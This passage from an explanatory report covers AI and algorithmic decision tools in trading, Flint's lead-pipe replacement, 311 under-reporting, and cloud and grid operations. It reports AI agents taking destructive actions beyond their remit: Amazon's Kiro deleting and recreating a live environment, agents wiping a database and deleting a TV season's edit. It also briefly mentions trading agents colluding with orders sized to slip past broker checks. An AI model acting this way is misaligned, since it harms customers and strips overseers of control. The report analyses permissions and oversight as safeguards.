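Agents do much worse in tests on newer data. In StockBench, a test on share prices from March to July 2025, most language-model agents failed to beat buying and holding, according to *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). *AI-Trader* (2025), which let agents trade in live markets, found that most had poor returns and weak risk management. *LiveTradeBench* (2025), another live test, found that a model's performance on general benchmarks was a poor predictor of how well it traded.

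Wang ran the largest of these comparisons, with 91 runs of six models on 56 large US stocks in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Wang measured alpha, the part of a return not explained by general market movements or common investment styles. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average was −2.3 per cent a year. From January to November 2026, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6 to 8.1 per cent in runs that hid company names and dates. Over the same period, a fund tracking the S&P 500 share index gained 12.1 per cent, and a simple rule that bought rising stocks made 19.0 per cent.

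The agents' trades did about as well as random picks from the same sector on the same day. The agents favoured companies with good news, but in tests on two of the models, removing the headlines made no clear difference to returns. Only an alpha of roughly 14 per cent a year or more would be detectable in a single run, so the average over all the runs is better evidence. The models were small or mid-sized, and a stronger one might do better.

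These results complicate the memory explanation. All six models were trained on data extending past 2022, yet they earned no significant alpha in 2020 or 2022, even when Wang showed them the real company names and dates. An agent may remember how a stock moved without using that memory when it trades. A good backtest is still weak evidence of skill, because the tester can't tell from the profit alone whether the agent relied on memory.

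Luck also affects an agent's returns. When Wang repeated a test with the same model and changed only the random seed, the two returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, compared with a gap of 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026. A firm that tries ten agents once each and keeps the one with the highest return may therefore have picked the luckiest.

### Crises that the record barely contains

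A firm can prevent an agent from relying on remembered prices by testing it only on prices from after its training data ends, but that period is short and will probably be calm. If severe crashes came at random about once every ten years, a ten-month test would have a 92 per cent chance of containing none, and a five-year test would have a 61 per cent chance. An agent could take large risks throughout such a test and still look skilful. Over-pruned agents make the opposite error and avoid large orders because of losses that were bad luck.

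Wang's 2020 test includes a crash in which US shares lost a third of their value in 23 trading days. In runs that hid names and dates, the agents had 69 per cent of their money in shares at the peak on 19 February and 14 per cent at the low on 23 March. They sold near the bottom and missed much of the rebound, with only 42 per cent in shares by the end of June, after most of the recovery. This is one crash, and the next may have a different cause and speed. Old prices also reflect the traders of the time, and a crash in which thousands of similar agents sold together could look quite different.

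A firm can limit the damage from a crisis without predicting it. When Wang added a rule to the prompt of an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30 per cent in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the agent's largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 percentage points. A rule in a prompt works only if the agent follows it, but separate software can enforce a limit by blocking orders whatever the agent does.

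### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, showed in 2012 what can happen without such a limit, although its software did not learn. While Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

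When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders without tracking whether it had already bought or sold enough. According to the SEC's October 2013 order against the firm, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. Knight lost more than $460 million, needed a rescue from investors within days and merged with a rival the next year.

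The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule, adopted in November 2010. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no checks. The rule requires a broker with access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be mistakes, before they reach the market. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight had capital limits, but had not connected them to anything that could stop its orders.

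The rule makes it fairly clear who is responsible for a runaway trading agent. A broker can't excuse missing controls by blaming a customer's software or a supplier's model, because the duty applies to every order it sends. Responsibility is less clear when a hospital buys a triage score. Establishing why an agent placed an order is much harder. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision, and the guidance on model risk that US bank supervisors issued in April 2026 does not cover AI agents.

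Preset limits also catch only orders that are too large or plainly wrong. Agents that collude in the way Dou and colleagues describe place orders that are slightly too small. Each order would pass a broker's checks, so to detect the collusion a supervisor would have to compare the agents' behaviour with what competing traders would have done.

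## Ranking homes for lead pipe replacement in Flint

In 2016 the city of Flint, Michigan, began replacing the lead pipes that carried water into homes, without knowing which homes had them. Researchers built a model that ranked homes by their chance of having lead pipes, and for a time the city used it to decide where to dig. A crew can see what a pipe is made of by digging down to it, whereas experts can disagree about a triage level or the relevance of an email.

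Flint's water crisis began in April 2014, when a state-appointed emergency manager switched the city's water supply from Detroit's system to the Flint River to save money. Officials did not treat the river water properly, so it corroded the pipes and picked up lead. Much of the lead came from service lines, the pipes that connect each building to the water main. The state and federal governments later put more than $125 million towards replacing lines made of lead or galvanised steel, which the replacement programme also treated as hazardous.

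### What the city's records showed

Flint's records consisted of hand-marked maps and more than 100,000 index cards, which officials found in the water department's basement. Some entries read "Copper/?" and many were blank. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) compared the records with pipes that crews and inspectors had since checked. Of 1,489 homes listed as copper, about a quarter had lead or galvanised steel in at least one section of the line. Of 84 listed as lead, 24 had copper throughout. Where the record gave no material, 90 per cent of the homes had hazardous pipes. Crews had mostly gone to homes where they expected lead, so these rates don't describe the whole city.

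The researchers kept the faulty records as one input among several. The most informative inputs were the home's age, value and location. The model combined many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. It estimated the chance of hazardous material in the city's section of the line and in the owner's. A second statistical layer then adjusted the estimates by voting precinct, relying on local results where crews had checked many pipes and moving the estimate towards the city-wide average where they had checked few.

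The decision trees scored a hazardous home higher than a safe one about 94% of the time. That test used randomly chosen homes, which makes the task easier because next-door houses often have the same kind of pipe. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) describes a stricter approach that keeps whole neighbourhoods out of the training data.

### Choosing some digs to gain information

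The first crews visited 36 homes with risk factors such as high lead readings, pregnant women or young children, and 33 of the homes had hazardous pipes. The next phase used similar criteria and found lead at 165 of 171 homes. The city therefore had selective labels, since it knew the pipe material mainly where officials had expected lead. These homes were also concentrated in three neighbourhoods. A model trained on them alone would have predicted lead almost everywhere.

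When a home's score is too high, crews dig there, find copper and add the result to the data, which corrects the error. A score that is too low can last for years because crews don't dig at that home, just as over-pruned trading agents stop placing large orders.

The researchers persuaded the city to check some homes with a hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it up. The small hole lets workers see both sections of the line. Each inspection cost as little as $250, while a full excavation cost $2,500 if the pipe was copper and $5,000 if the crew replaced the pipe. The city largely let the researchers choose where to inspect. They picked some homes to represent the whole city and others that were of particular interest. A random sample fills the gap in the data because a home's chance of selection doesn't depend on what officials already believe about it.

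For later rounds, Abernethy and colleagues proposed importance weighted active learning. This method picks homes at random but gives better odds to those whose results should improve the model most. In their simulations, these homes had about a 70 per cent chance of being hazardous. The standard form of the method then weights each result in inverse proportion to the home's chance of selection, so a home with a 1 in 10 chance counts as ten homes. This weighting keeps the preference for uncertain homes from distorting the model.

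Inspections can also save money directly. If a home has a probability p of hazardous pipes, the expected costs are

inspect first: 250 + 5,000p

excavate at once: 5,000p + 2,500(1 − p).

Inspecting first is cheaper whenever p is below 90 per cent. However, 20 to 25 per cent of inspections failed because hydrovacs could not dig through pavement. If a quarter fail, the threshold drops to about 87 per cent.

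The researchers replayed the work of 2016 and 2017 in a simulation to see what their full method would have achieved. The method cut the simulated share of replacement visits that found only safe pipes from 18.8 to 2 per cent, and the cost of each successful replacement from $5,818 to $5,196. The simulation ignored the time crews spend moving between homes. In practice, the researchers had less influence over replacements than over inspections because replacements were more politically sensitive, so the crews' success in those years can't all be attributed to the model.

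### The fall in 2018

At the end of 2017 Flint hired the engineering firm AECOM on a $5 million contract to speed up the programme. AECOM set the model's predictions aside, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), a reprint of Alexis Madrigal's report for *The Atlantic*. A court settlement brought the model back in 2019. The 2019 figures below cover part of the year. They come from *MLive*, a summary of local reporting by BlueConduit, the company that grew out of the model.

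| Year | How the city chose homes | Homes checked | Hazardous lines found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Largely by the model | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70% |
| 2018 | Across all wards, often whole blocks | 10,531 | 1,567 | 15% |
| 2019 | Partly from the model's list | 3,863 | 1,413 | 37% |

The 2019 average combines a hit rate of 64 per cent at homes on the model's list with a rate of 3 per cent at other homes.

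Some of the fall in 2018 was unavoidable, because crews had already replaced many of the pipes that were easiest to find. By the end of 2017, they had checked about 9,900 homes and replaced about 6,500 lines. The settlement programme eventually checked 28,000 homes and replaced nearly 11,000 lines, according to *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*, a case history by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that sued the city. About a quarter of the homes still unchecked at the start of 2018 therefore had hazardous pipes. But even random digging among them should have beaten 15 per cent, and the model's list reached 64 per cent a year later, when fewer hazardous pipes remained.

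Crews concentrated their digging in the wrong places. From January to August 2018, they checked 1,220 homes in the Second Ward and found hazardous pipes at 46. In the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most remaining lead, they checked 163 homes and found hazardous pipes at 156. Webb and colleagues report 1,565 excavations in the five most heavily dug precincts that year, compared with 74 in the five precincts with the highest predicted rates. The model was not perfectly calibrated. In four of the five most heavily dug precincts, it predicted hit rates of 5 to 23 per cent, and the actual rates were 0 to 5 per cent, but it correctly identified these precincts as poor places to look.

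### Why the city set the model aside

A poor handover is part of the explanation. AECOM's contract began after the previous team's had ended, so the two teams never worked together. AECOM's project manager, Alan Wong, said the firm had received only a heat map of the city. Eric Schwartz, one of the model's developers, said his team had offered a score for every address. He sent Wong five emails between January and May 2018 and got no reply.

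The mayor, Karen Weaver, also wanted work in every ward. Wong said the administration did not want to explain to a councillor why a district had none. Residents complained when crews dug up a neighbour's pipe and skipped theirs, so Weaver told AECOM to dig at every house on the selected blocks. In mid-2018, after some pipes that had looked like copper turned out to contain lead, she stopped the hydrovac inspections and insisted on full excavation.

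Weaver had a reasonable case for digging at every home to check the pipes. A low score doesn't prove that a pipe is safe, and officials had dismissed residents' complaints about the water during the crisis. Wong said people would not trust a computer model's prediction that their pipes were safe. But the city could dig at every home without starting with those least likely to have lead.

### The court settlement and the order of work

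A group of local pastors, NRDC and other plaintiffs had won a settlement in March 2017 that required the city to replace hazardous lines and the state to provide up to $97 million. They now argued that Flint was breaking its promise to remove the pipes quickly. The state, which reimbursed the city for the work, said it would suspend payments because of how the city was choosing homes.

In February 2019 the city agreed to use the model again. According to NRDC's *Flint Safe Water Case Update*, crews had to finish a list of up to 5,200 addresses with the highest predicted risk before digging elsewhere, with limited exceptions. The city also had to report its progress monthly. BlueConduit's figures suggest that crews still did a good deal of work at other addresses that year.

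A year later the city tried to avoid digging at most of 180 homes in two neighbourhoods, arguing that they were too new to have lead. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to allow this in *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Fourth Motion to Enforce Settlement Agreement* (2020). The city's records for these homes were incomplete, the model predicted hazardous lines at 48 of them, and three of eight earlier digs there had found some. Lawson held that the likelihood of finding lead determined only how urgent a dig was and did not excuse the city from doing it.

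### Who could overrule the ranking and who paid

The model's developers had no power to make anyone follow it. The mayor could override it by changing the digging plan, the contractor could ignore it, and the state could withhold money. A resident could refuse a dig but could not move up the queue. Only the court could compel the city to follow the list, and that took a lawsuit by residents and organisations with lawyers.

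Webb and colleagues estimate the cost of a low hit rate with a simple formula. If the hit rate is r, a replacement costs $5,000, and an excavation that finds a safe pipe costs $3,000, then the average cost of each replacement is

5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1).

The formula gives about $6,300 at a hit rate of 70 per cent and $22,000 at 15 per cent. It overstates the waste in 2018 because some checks used cheaper hydrovacs. The city also eventually dug at nearly every eligible home, so most of the excavations that found copper came too early but did not add to the total number of digs.

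The lasting harm was the delay for households that still had lead pipes. At the end of 2018, Schwartz estimated that between 4,964 and 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines. Madrigal concluded that nearly all of them might have been removed that year if the 2017 approach had continued. The settlement provided tap filters, which would have reduced the harm for people who used them. AECOM's contract was renewed, with another $1.1 million allocated.

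Other delays had nothing to do with the model. Flint repeatedly missed deadlines, a federal judge found the city in contempt in March 2024, and the state took over the remaining work. Bridge Michigan reported in 2023 that many residents still had holes in their yards or broken pavements where crews had dug. According to the State of Michigan (2026), the work required by the settlement ended in mid-2025, and crews then dealt with roughly 500 more lead lines. It put the total cost at about $140 million.

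Flint announced in August 2026 that it had no active lead service lines left. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) reports 31,930 excavated addresses, with 11,600 lines replaced, 1,380 cut off and 18,950 found to be copper. The city disconnected properties whose owners refused an inspection or could not be reached. Anyone who wants the water turned back on must pay for the inspection and any new pipe.

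### Pipe inventories across the United States

Many other US cities still don't know where their lead pipes are. Federal rules require water systems to identify all their lead lines and publish the results, and a rule issued in October 2024 requires them to remove virtually all of those lines within ten years. About 6,300 systems serving 3.8 million people had not submitted an inventory by September 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The push to remove lead pipes is on* (2026). Many of these systems must be small, since they serve an average of about 600 people each. Water systems must also warn households every year if their line is lead or might be, Newsday reports.

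The Environmental Protection Agency published lead pipe guidance for utilities in August 2026. *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections* (Willson, 2026) reports that critics said the guidance offered work-arounds that could delay replacement. A trade association of water utilities is challenging the 2024 lead pipe rule. The Trump administration defended the rule alongside environmental groups at a court hearing on 30 September, according to *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (NRDC, 2026).

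BlueConduit now sells predictions to other communities and reports a hit rate above 90 per cent for customers that have begun replacing pipes, according to the University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out*. That figure measures precision, which a city could raise above 90 per cent by digging only at the most obvious homes. To estimate recall, the city would also have to check a random sample of homes with low scores.

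### Repairs that depend on residents' complaints

Cities often rely on residents to report problems above ground, such as potholes and fallen trees. New York's 311 service receives more than 3 million such reports a year. A neighbourhood that sends few reports may have few problems, or its residents may be slow to report them, and the city can't tell which from the number of reports alone.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to do so using repeated reports of the same incident. The first report shows that the incident exists. Further reports, over a known period, show how quickly people in that area report such things. If each incident attracts reports independently at a steady average rate λ, the estimate is

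λ = number of repeat reports / total time observed after the first reports,

and the average delay between an incident and its first report is 1/λ.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have ten reported fallen branches, and the city tracks repeat reports of each branch for ten days after the first. The first neighbourhood sends 50 repeat reports over those 100 branch-days, or one every two days per branch. The second sends 25, or one every four days. Although both have the same number of incidents on record, a branch in the second neighbourhood typically lies for four days before anyone reports it, compared with two in the first.

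The researchers counted repeat reports until the city's inspection or repair, or for a fixed time, 100 days in the main analysis. The choice of period matters because if they stopped just before the second report, they would always count zero repeats.

They applied a fuller version of the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees made between June 2017 and June 2020, accounting for each tree's condition and the type and risk of the problem. The table shows the estimated average delays for three kinds of incident.

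| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as fast as others. Reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger White population, even after accounting for population density. These associations don't show why people report less. The comparison between boroughs is more reliable than the exact number of days, because many incidents drew no repeat reports and the model needed a separate adjustment for them.

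The method works best for public problems that strangers notice separately. It is poorly suited to bed bugs in a block of flats, where neighbours talk before anyone calls. It could also mislead if people in one area were more likely to assume that someone else had already reported a problem, since that would reduce repeat reports without delaying the first.

Slow repairs added to the inequality caused by slow reporting. For the most dangerous tree problems, the median time from incident to repair was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. Residents of the Bronx reported such problems quickly, but the city was slow to fix them. A parks department that ranked jobs only by when reports arrived would not account for how long each hazard had gone unreported.

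The department where Bhandaram worked considered ranking incidents by their estimated start instead of the date of the first report, or sending more crews to areas with slow reporting. It also considered sending inspectors to those areas without waiting for a complaint, as Flint did when it checked pipes for lead.

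## AI agents that operate cloud services and power grids

An AI agent that runs computer systems can diagnose a fault and carry out the repair itself, whereas in Flint a model ranked the homes and people decided where to dig. In December 2025, a repair by Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, interrupted part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out computing power and storage. Amazon uses Kiro internally and also sells it to customers.

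### The interruption of December 2025

The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which summarises that report, engineers let Kiro change a system that customers use. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the same permissions. The change did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

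In its published reply, Amazon blamed user error, not AI. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using broader permissions than expected. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services, in one of the company's 39 regions. GeekWire reports that the region is in mainland China. Amazon's main computing, storage and database services kept running, and the company says it received no customer enquiries about the interruption. In its reply, Amazon calls the event brief but doesn't give its duration or deny that Kiro deleted the environment.

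The two sides also disagree about where a second incident happened. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that another of the company's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in a separate outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

### Why both explanations can be true

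According to the Financial Times's account, the accident happened because the agent made a drastic choice and had the permissions to act on it. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion, and a smaller repair would probably have done no harm even with the same broad role.

If the cause was user error, the engineer and whoever set up the role are responsible, and the remedy is tighter permissions. The team that built Kiro shares the responsibility if the agent was at fault, in which case the agent needs to avoid drastic repairs or ask first. Amazon was both provider and deployer, so it had to deal with the fault either way. The difference matters more to an outside company that buys Kiro. Amazon says that users must configure which actions Kiro can take. By that reasoning, a customer who set up a role badly would be responsible for whatever Kiro deleted. GeekWire notes that Amazon sells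 these tools to AWS customers, which makes talk of AI-caused outages especially unwelcome. Amazon therefore has a motive to blame the permissions, though that explanation may still be correct.

Kiro also asks for authorisation by default before it acts. In its statements, Amazon doesn't explain whether the engineer had relaxed this setting or had approved the deletion without understanding its effect. A company could lock the setting so that engineers can't relax it. Mistaken approvals are harder to prevent, because a person who approves dozens of harmless requests a day may stop reading them.

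Amazon argues that any developer tool, or an engineer typing commands by hand, could have caused the same fault. The permissions did allow that, but agents and engineers may not cause such faults equally often. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing this would require comparing the rates of harmful changes made by agents and by engineers with the same permissions and similar tasks, and Amazon's reply does not include those figures. Even if both made one harmful change in 10,000, agents making ten times as many changes would cause ten times as many outages. Ordinary automation can do far more damage than Kiro did. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a much larger outage in October 2025, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

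After the December incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. A second reviewer can catch mistakes by a person or an agent, so the rule is consistent with either having caused the incident. The Decoder, however, finds the rule hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

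### An outage that began with an old wiki page

An agent can contribute to an outage even if it has no permission to change anything. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that, according to Amazon, only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A triage model can similarly pick up errors from a hospital's records.

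Amazon again gave a cause other than AI, saying publicly that its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have, according to Fortune (2026). An early version of an internal document listed changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor in a series of incidents, but the reference was removed before the staff meeting to discuss the document. In a note to staff, senior vice president Dave Treadwell acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

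### What grid operators use AI for

A grid operator balances electricity supply and demand across a region and directs power stations and lines that mostly belong to other companies. Operators use AI mainly for forecasting and for paperwork that takes up their engineers' time.

Forecasting suits machine learning well because operators can soon compare every forecast, such as one of tomorrow's demand, with the true figure. The records therefore have few selective labels. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90 per cent of the state's electricity demand. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two systems already in use. One forecasts how much charge batteries will hold and how much power large, flexible customers will draw, and the other detects unusual market prices.

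Operators also have to decide when owners may take lines and power stations out of service for maintenance. California ISO, which runs most of California's grid, is testing Genie, a language-model tool for these requests, with the software company OATI. The developers trained its models on past outages, internal dictionaries and operating procedures, according to Latitude Media. Genie can compare a planned outage with earlier ones on the same equipment and flag a mismatch to the operators, GovTech reports. An outage that matches earlier ones may still be risky, for example if a large data centre has since opened near the line.

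New power stations must apply to connect to the grid, and the wait can be long. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states and Washington, D.C., checks applications with HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, PJM's chief strategy officer Khan (2026) writes that one of the tool's tasks is to find gaps in an applicant's proof that it controls its proposed site. A false alarm delays the applicant, but staff can correct it before anyone builds anything. Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves* that ERCOT is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding similar tools, and others that support operators in real time, through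 its Genesis Mission.

### How much control stays with people

Khan writes that PJM is "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" and that the operator's discretion matters more than ever. ERCOT takes a similar view of language models. In its paper, ERCOT writes that they lack safety guardrails, grounding in physics and training data from the power industry, and recommends them as supporting tools under expert oversight.

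For decades, relays have automatically disconnected faulty power lines, because a fault can destroy equipment before a person has read the alarm. Relays follow fixed rules that engineers can test in advance. Control room operators still make the slower decisions, such as which power stations to start, which lines to switch and how to recover from a fault.

AI is beginning to influence those slower decisions by selecting what operators see. During an alarm flood, a control room can receive about 1,000 alarms an hour, according to NLR (2025), a US national energy laboratory. NLR's research assistant, eGridGPT, combines a language model with grid simulations and recommends actions to operators. EPRI (2026), the power industry's research institute, has built a tool that answers plain-language questions about alarms and operating data. Both tools leave the decision to a person. But if a summary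 of 1,000 alarms leaves out the one that matters, the operator sees no reason to act, despite having full authority to do so. Amazon's engineer was in a similar position after reading the advice drawn from the wiki.

### Why operating logs teach little about rare failures

Suppose a utility has 2,000 large transformers and 10 fail in a typical year. A model that never predicts a failure would be correct for 99.5 per cent of them, so high accuracy means little. A more useful model might flag 8 of the 10 that will fail, along with 5 per cent of the healthy ones. Of the roughly 108 transformers it flagged, only about one in 13 would fail that year.

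These predictions could be excellent for choosing which transformers to inspect, because crews would find most of the coming failures by checking about a twentieth of the equipment. But they can still be far too inaccurate for an agent to act on, since switching off all 108 transformers could cause the shortage the agent was meant to prevent.

Large blackouts are even harder to learn from, because they usually involve several failures at once. A grid with 1,000 lines has 499,500 possible pairs of failed lines and about 166 million sets of three. Even decades of logs will contain only a few of these combinations. Like hospital records, the logs also leave out problems that people prevented. If an operator reduces the flow on a line whenever it begins to overheat, the log will show no failure on that line.

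Engineers can simulate failures that have never happened, which hospitals can't do nearly as well for patients. NLR describes an automated outage study as running 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes. At that rate, testing every pair of lines in the example would take a little over ten days, and testing every set of three would take more than nine years, so engineers still have to choose which combinations to test. A simulation also includes only the behaviour that its builders knew about.

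An AI agent trained on grid logs from before data centres were common would have seen few, if any, of the sudden drops in demand that they can now cause. Cuthrell (2026) reports that in several recent events, more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load dropped off the North American grid within seconds. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, responded in May 2026 with its most serious class of alert. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) sets out essential actions for the companies NERC regulates. The alert concerns data centres as users of electricity, not AI in control rooms.

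### How a grid error differs from a bad ranking of patients

A patient whom a triage tool underrates may wait for an hour, and a nurse who walks past can still notice that the patient looks worse. On a grid, the time available is often shorter than anyone's reaction. When a grid suddenly loses generation, its frequency begins to fall at a rate of roughly

f × ΔP / (2 × H × S).

Here f is the normal frequency, 60 hertz in North America, ΔP is the power lost and S is the combined capacity of the running generators. H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the generators' spinning parts could supply their full output. Suppose an agent wrongly disconnects 1,000 megawatts from a grid with 50,000 megawatts of running generators and an H of 4 seconds. The frequency then falls by 0.15 hertz a second. Without any response, it would reach 59.5 hertz in just over three seconds, and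 at around that level relays start cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid. Normally, other generators and batteries respond automatically and stop the fall before then.

A single wrong action can also affect more people on a power grid than in healthcare triage. A triage tool that underrates patients' urgency harms them case by case, even if it is used nationally. When a power line fails, its power shifts at once to neighbouring lines, which can overload and fail in turn, so one wrong action can affect people hundreds of miles away. ERCOT's grid serves more than 27 million customers.

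Whether anyone can undo an agent's error depends on what it damaged. Operators can reconnect a healthy line within minutes, but a utility may wait more than a year for a new large transformer. A triage error that kills a patient can't be undone. People notice grid errors because the lights go out and instruments record the moment, whereas the US health score that ranked patients by cost could underrate Black patients' needs without setting off any alarm.

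### Permissions and the ability to undo

In April 2026 a coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). In October an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, and the deletion erased months of work weeks before release, according to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware). Nobody can supervise a nine-second deletion, so a company can only prevent it or restore the data, and a backup helps only if the agent's permissions don't extend to it.

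An operator can therefore set an agent's permissions according to how hard each action is to undo, as in this example.

| What the agent may do | In a cloud service | On a power grid | Recovering from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Examine error logs | Summarise alarms | Check the advice before acting on it |
| Propose | Draft a new setting | Suggest a date for maintenance | Reject the proposal |
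| Make small changes | Restart one server | Adjust a voltage within fixed limits | Restore the earlier setting |
| Make drastic changes | Delete an environment | Disconnect a power station | Rebuild or restart, which may take hours or longer |

Most of the benefit may come from the first three rows, since an agent that can't delete anything can still find a fault at 3 a.m. and draft the repair. But if the right repair is drastic, it has to wait until someone is awake to approve it. Separate software also has to enforce the limits, as the failure at Knight Capital showed.

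### What official guidance recommends

Nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. The guidance covers the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and circuit breakers. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because they can be unreliable and invent information.

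The guidance advises operators to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a person involved. Where possible, the control network should send data out to the AI system, which should have no standing connection back into the network. For example, a system that predicts when a generator will need repair can work from read-only data and send its recommendations through the operator's usual process for approving changes. If AWS had applied the same principle, Kiro could have proposed its repair but not carried it out.

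Operators should also introduce changes in stages, trying the AI system first on test equipment, then on more realistic systems that serve no customers, and only then in live use. Staging catches common faults more reliably than rare ones. If an agent makes 3,000 test changes without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000. At ten changes a day, that would mean three or four serious errors a year, so the agent still needs narrow permissions after it passes.

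For the errors that remain, CISA and its partners want operators to be able to switch to manual control or conventional automation at thresholds set in advance. On a grid, the fallback has to be automatic for the first few seconds. Manual control helps after that, if staff still know how to do it. The guidance warns that staff who rely on AI may lose those skills, and suggests that they practise checking its output against other sensors or their own senses. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators, who saw automation as essential but raised concerns about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. The sample is too small to show how common these views are. New York has begun to audit its utilities' use of AI and cites a risk in "growing dependency", according to Utility Dive's *AI in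 the Power Sector*.

Operators should log what an AI system received, what it produced and when, under an identity separate from any human user's. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer. If a log records an agent's actions under an engineer's name, investigators may be unable to tell which of them deleted a system, making it harder to settle whether the error was the user's or the agent's. Even a good log may not show why the agent acted. According to the guidance, it is an open question whether current methods for explaining AI decisions are adequate for industrial control.

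The agencies hold people ultimately responsible for safety, and they advise operators to agree in advance and in writing on how to divide duties with suppliers. They say contracts should require a supplier to disclose AI features built into its equipment, report signs that the AI can give bad advice, and let the operator switch certain features off. But the guidance only encourages these steps, and a small utility that buys from a large supplier may lack the bargaining power to insist on them.

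## What changes when many institutions use the same models

Suppose patients who need a specialist apply to two hospitals, and each hospital wrongly turns away 10 per cent of them. If the hospitals' mistakes are independent, 1 per cent of the patients (10 per cent of 10 per cent) get into neither. If both hospitals use the same model and make identical mistakes, 10 per cent get into neither. Each hospital correctly accepts 90 per cent of the patients in both cases, so testing each hospital's accuracy separately would not reveal the difference.

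The number of wrong refusals is also the same, 20 for every 100 patients. With independent errors, these refusals affect 19 people, 18 of whom can get in at the other hospital, whereas with identical errors they affect 10 people whom both hospitals turn away. The difference matters only to patients who would try a second hospital.

Real systems usually fall between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the overlap. If two systems have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of cases that both get wrong is

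p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two hospitals each wrongly turn away 10 per cent of patients, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then 1 + 9ρ per cent of patients would be turned away by both. A correlation of 0.3 would raise that share from 1 per cent to 3.7 per cent.

The formula also shows that buying from a second supplier may help less than a hospital expects, because a less accurate second model can cancel out the benefit of variety. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana had pairs of language models judge the same true and false claims, and read the judgements from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the judgements, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

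### How a more accurate algorithm can worsen the overall result

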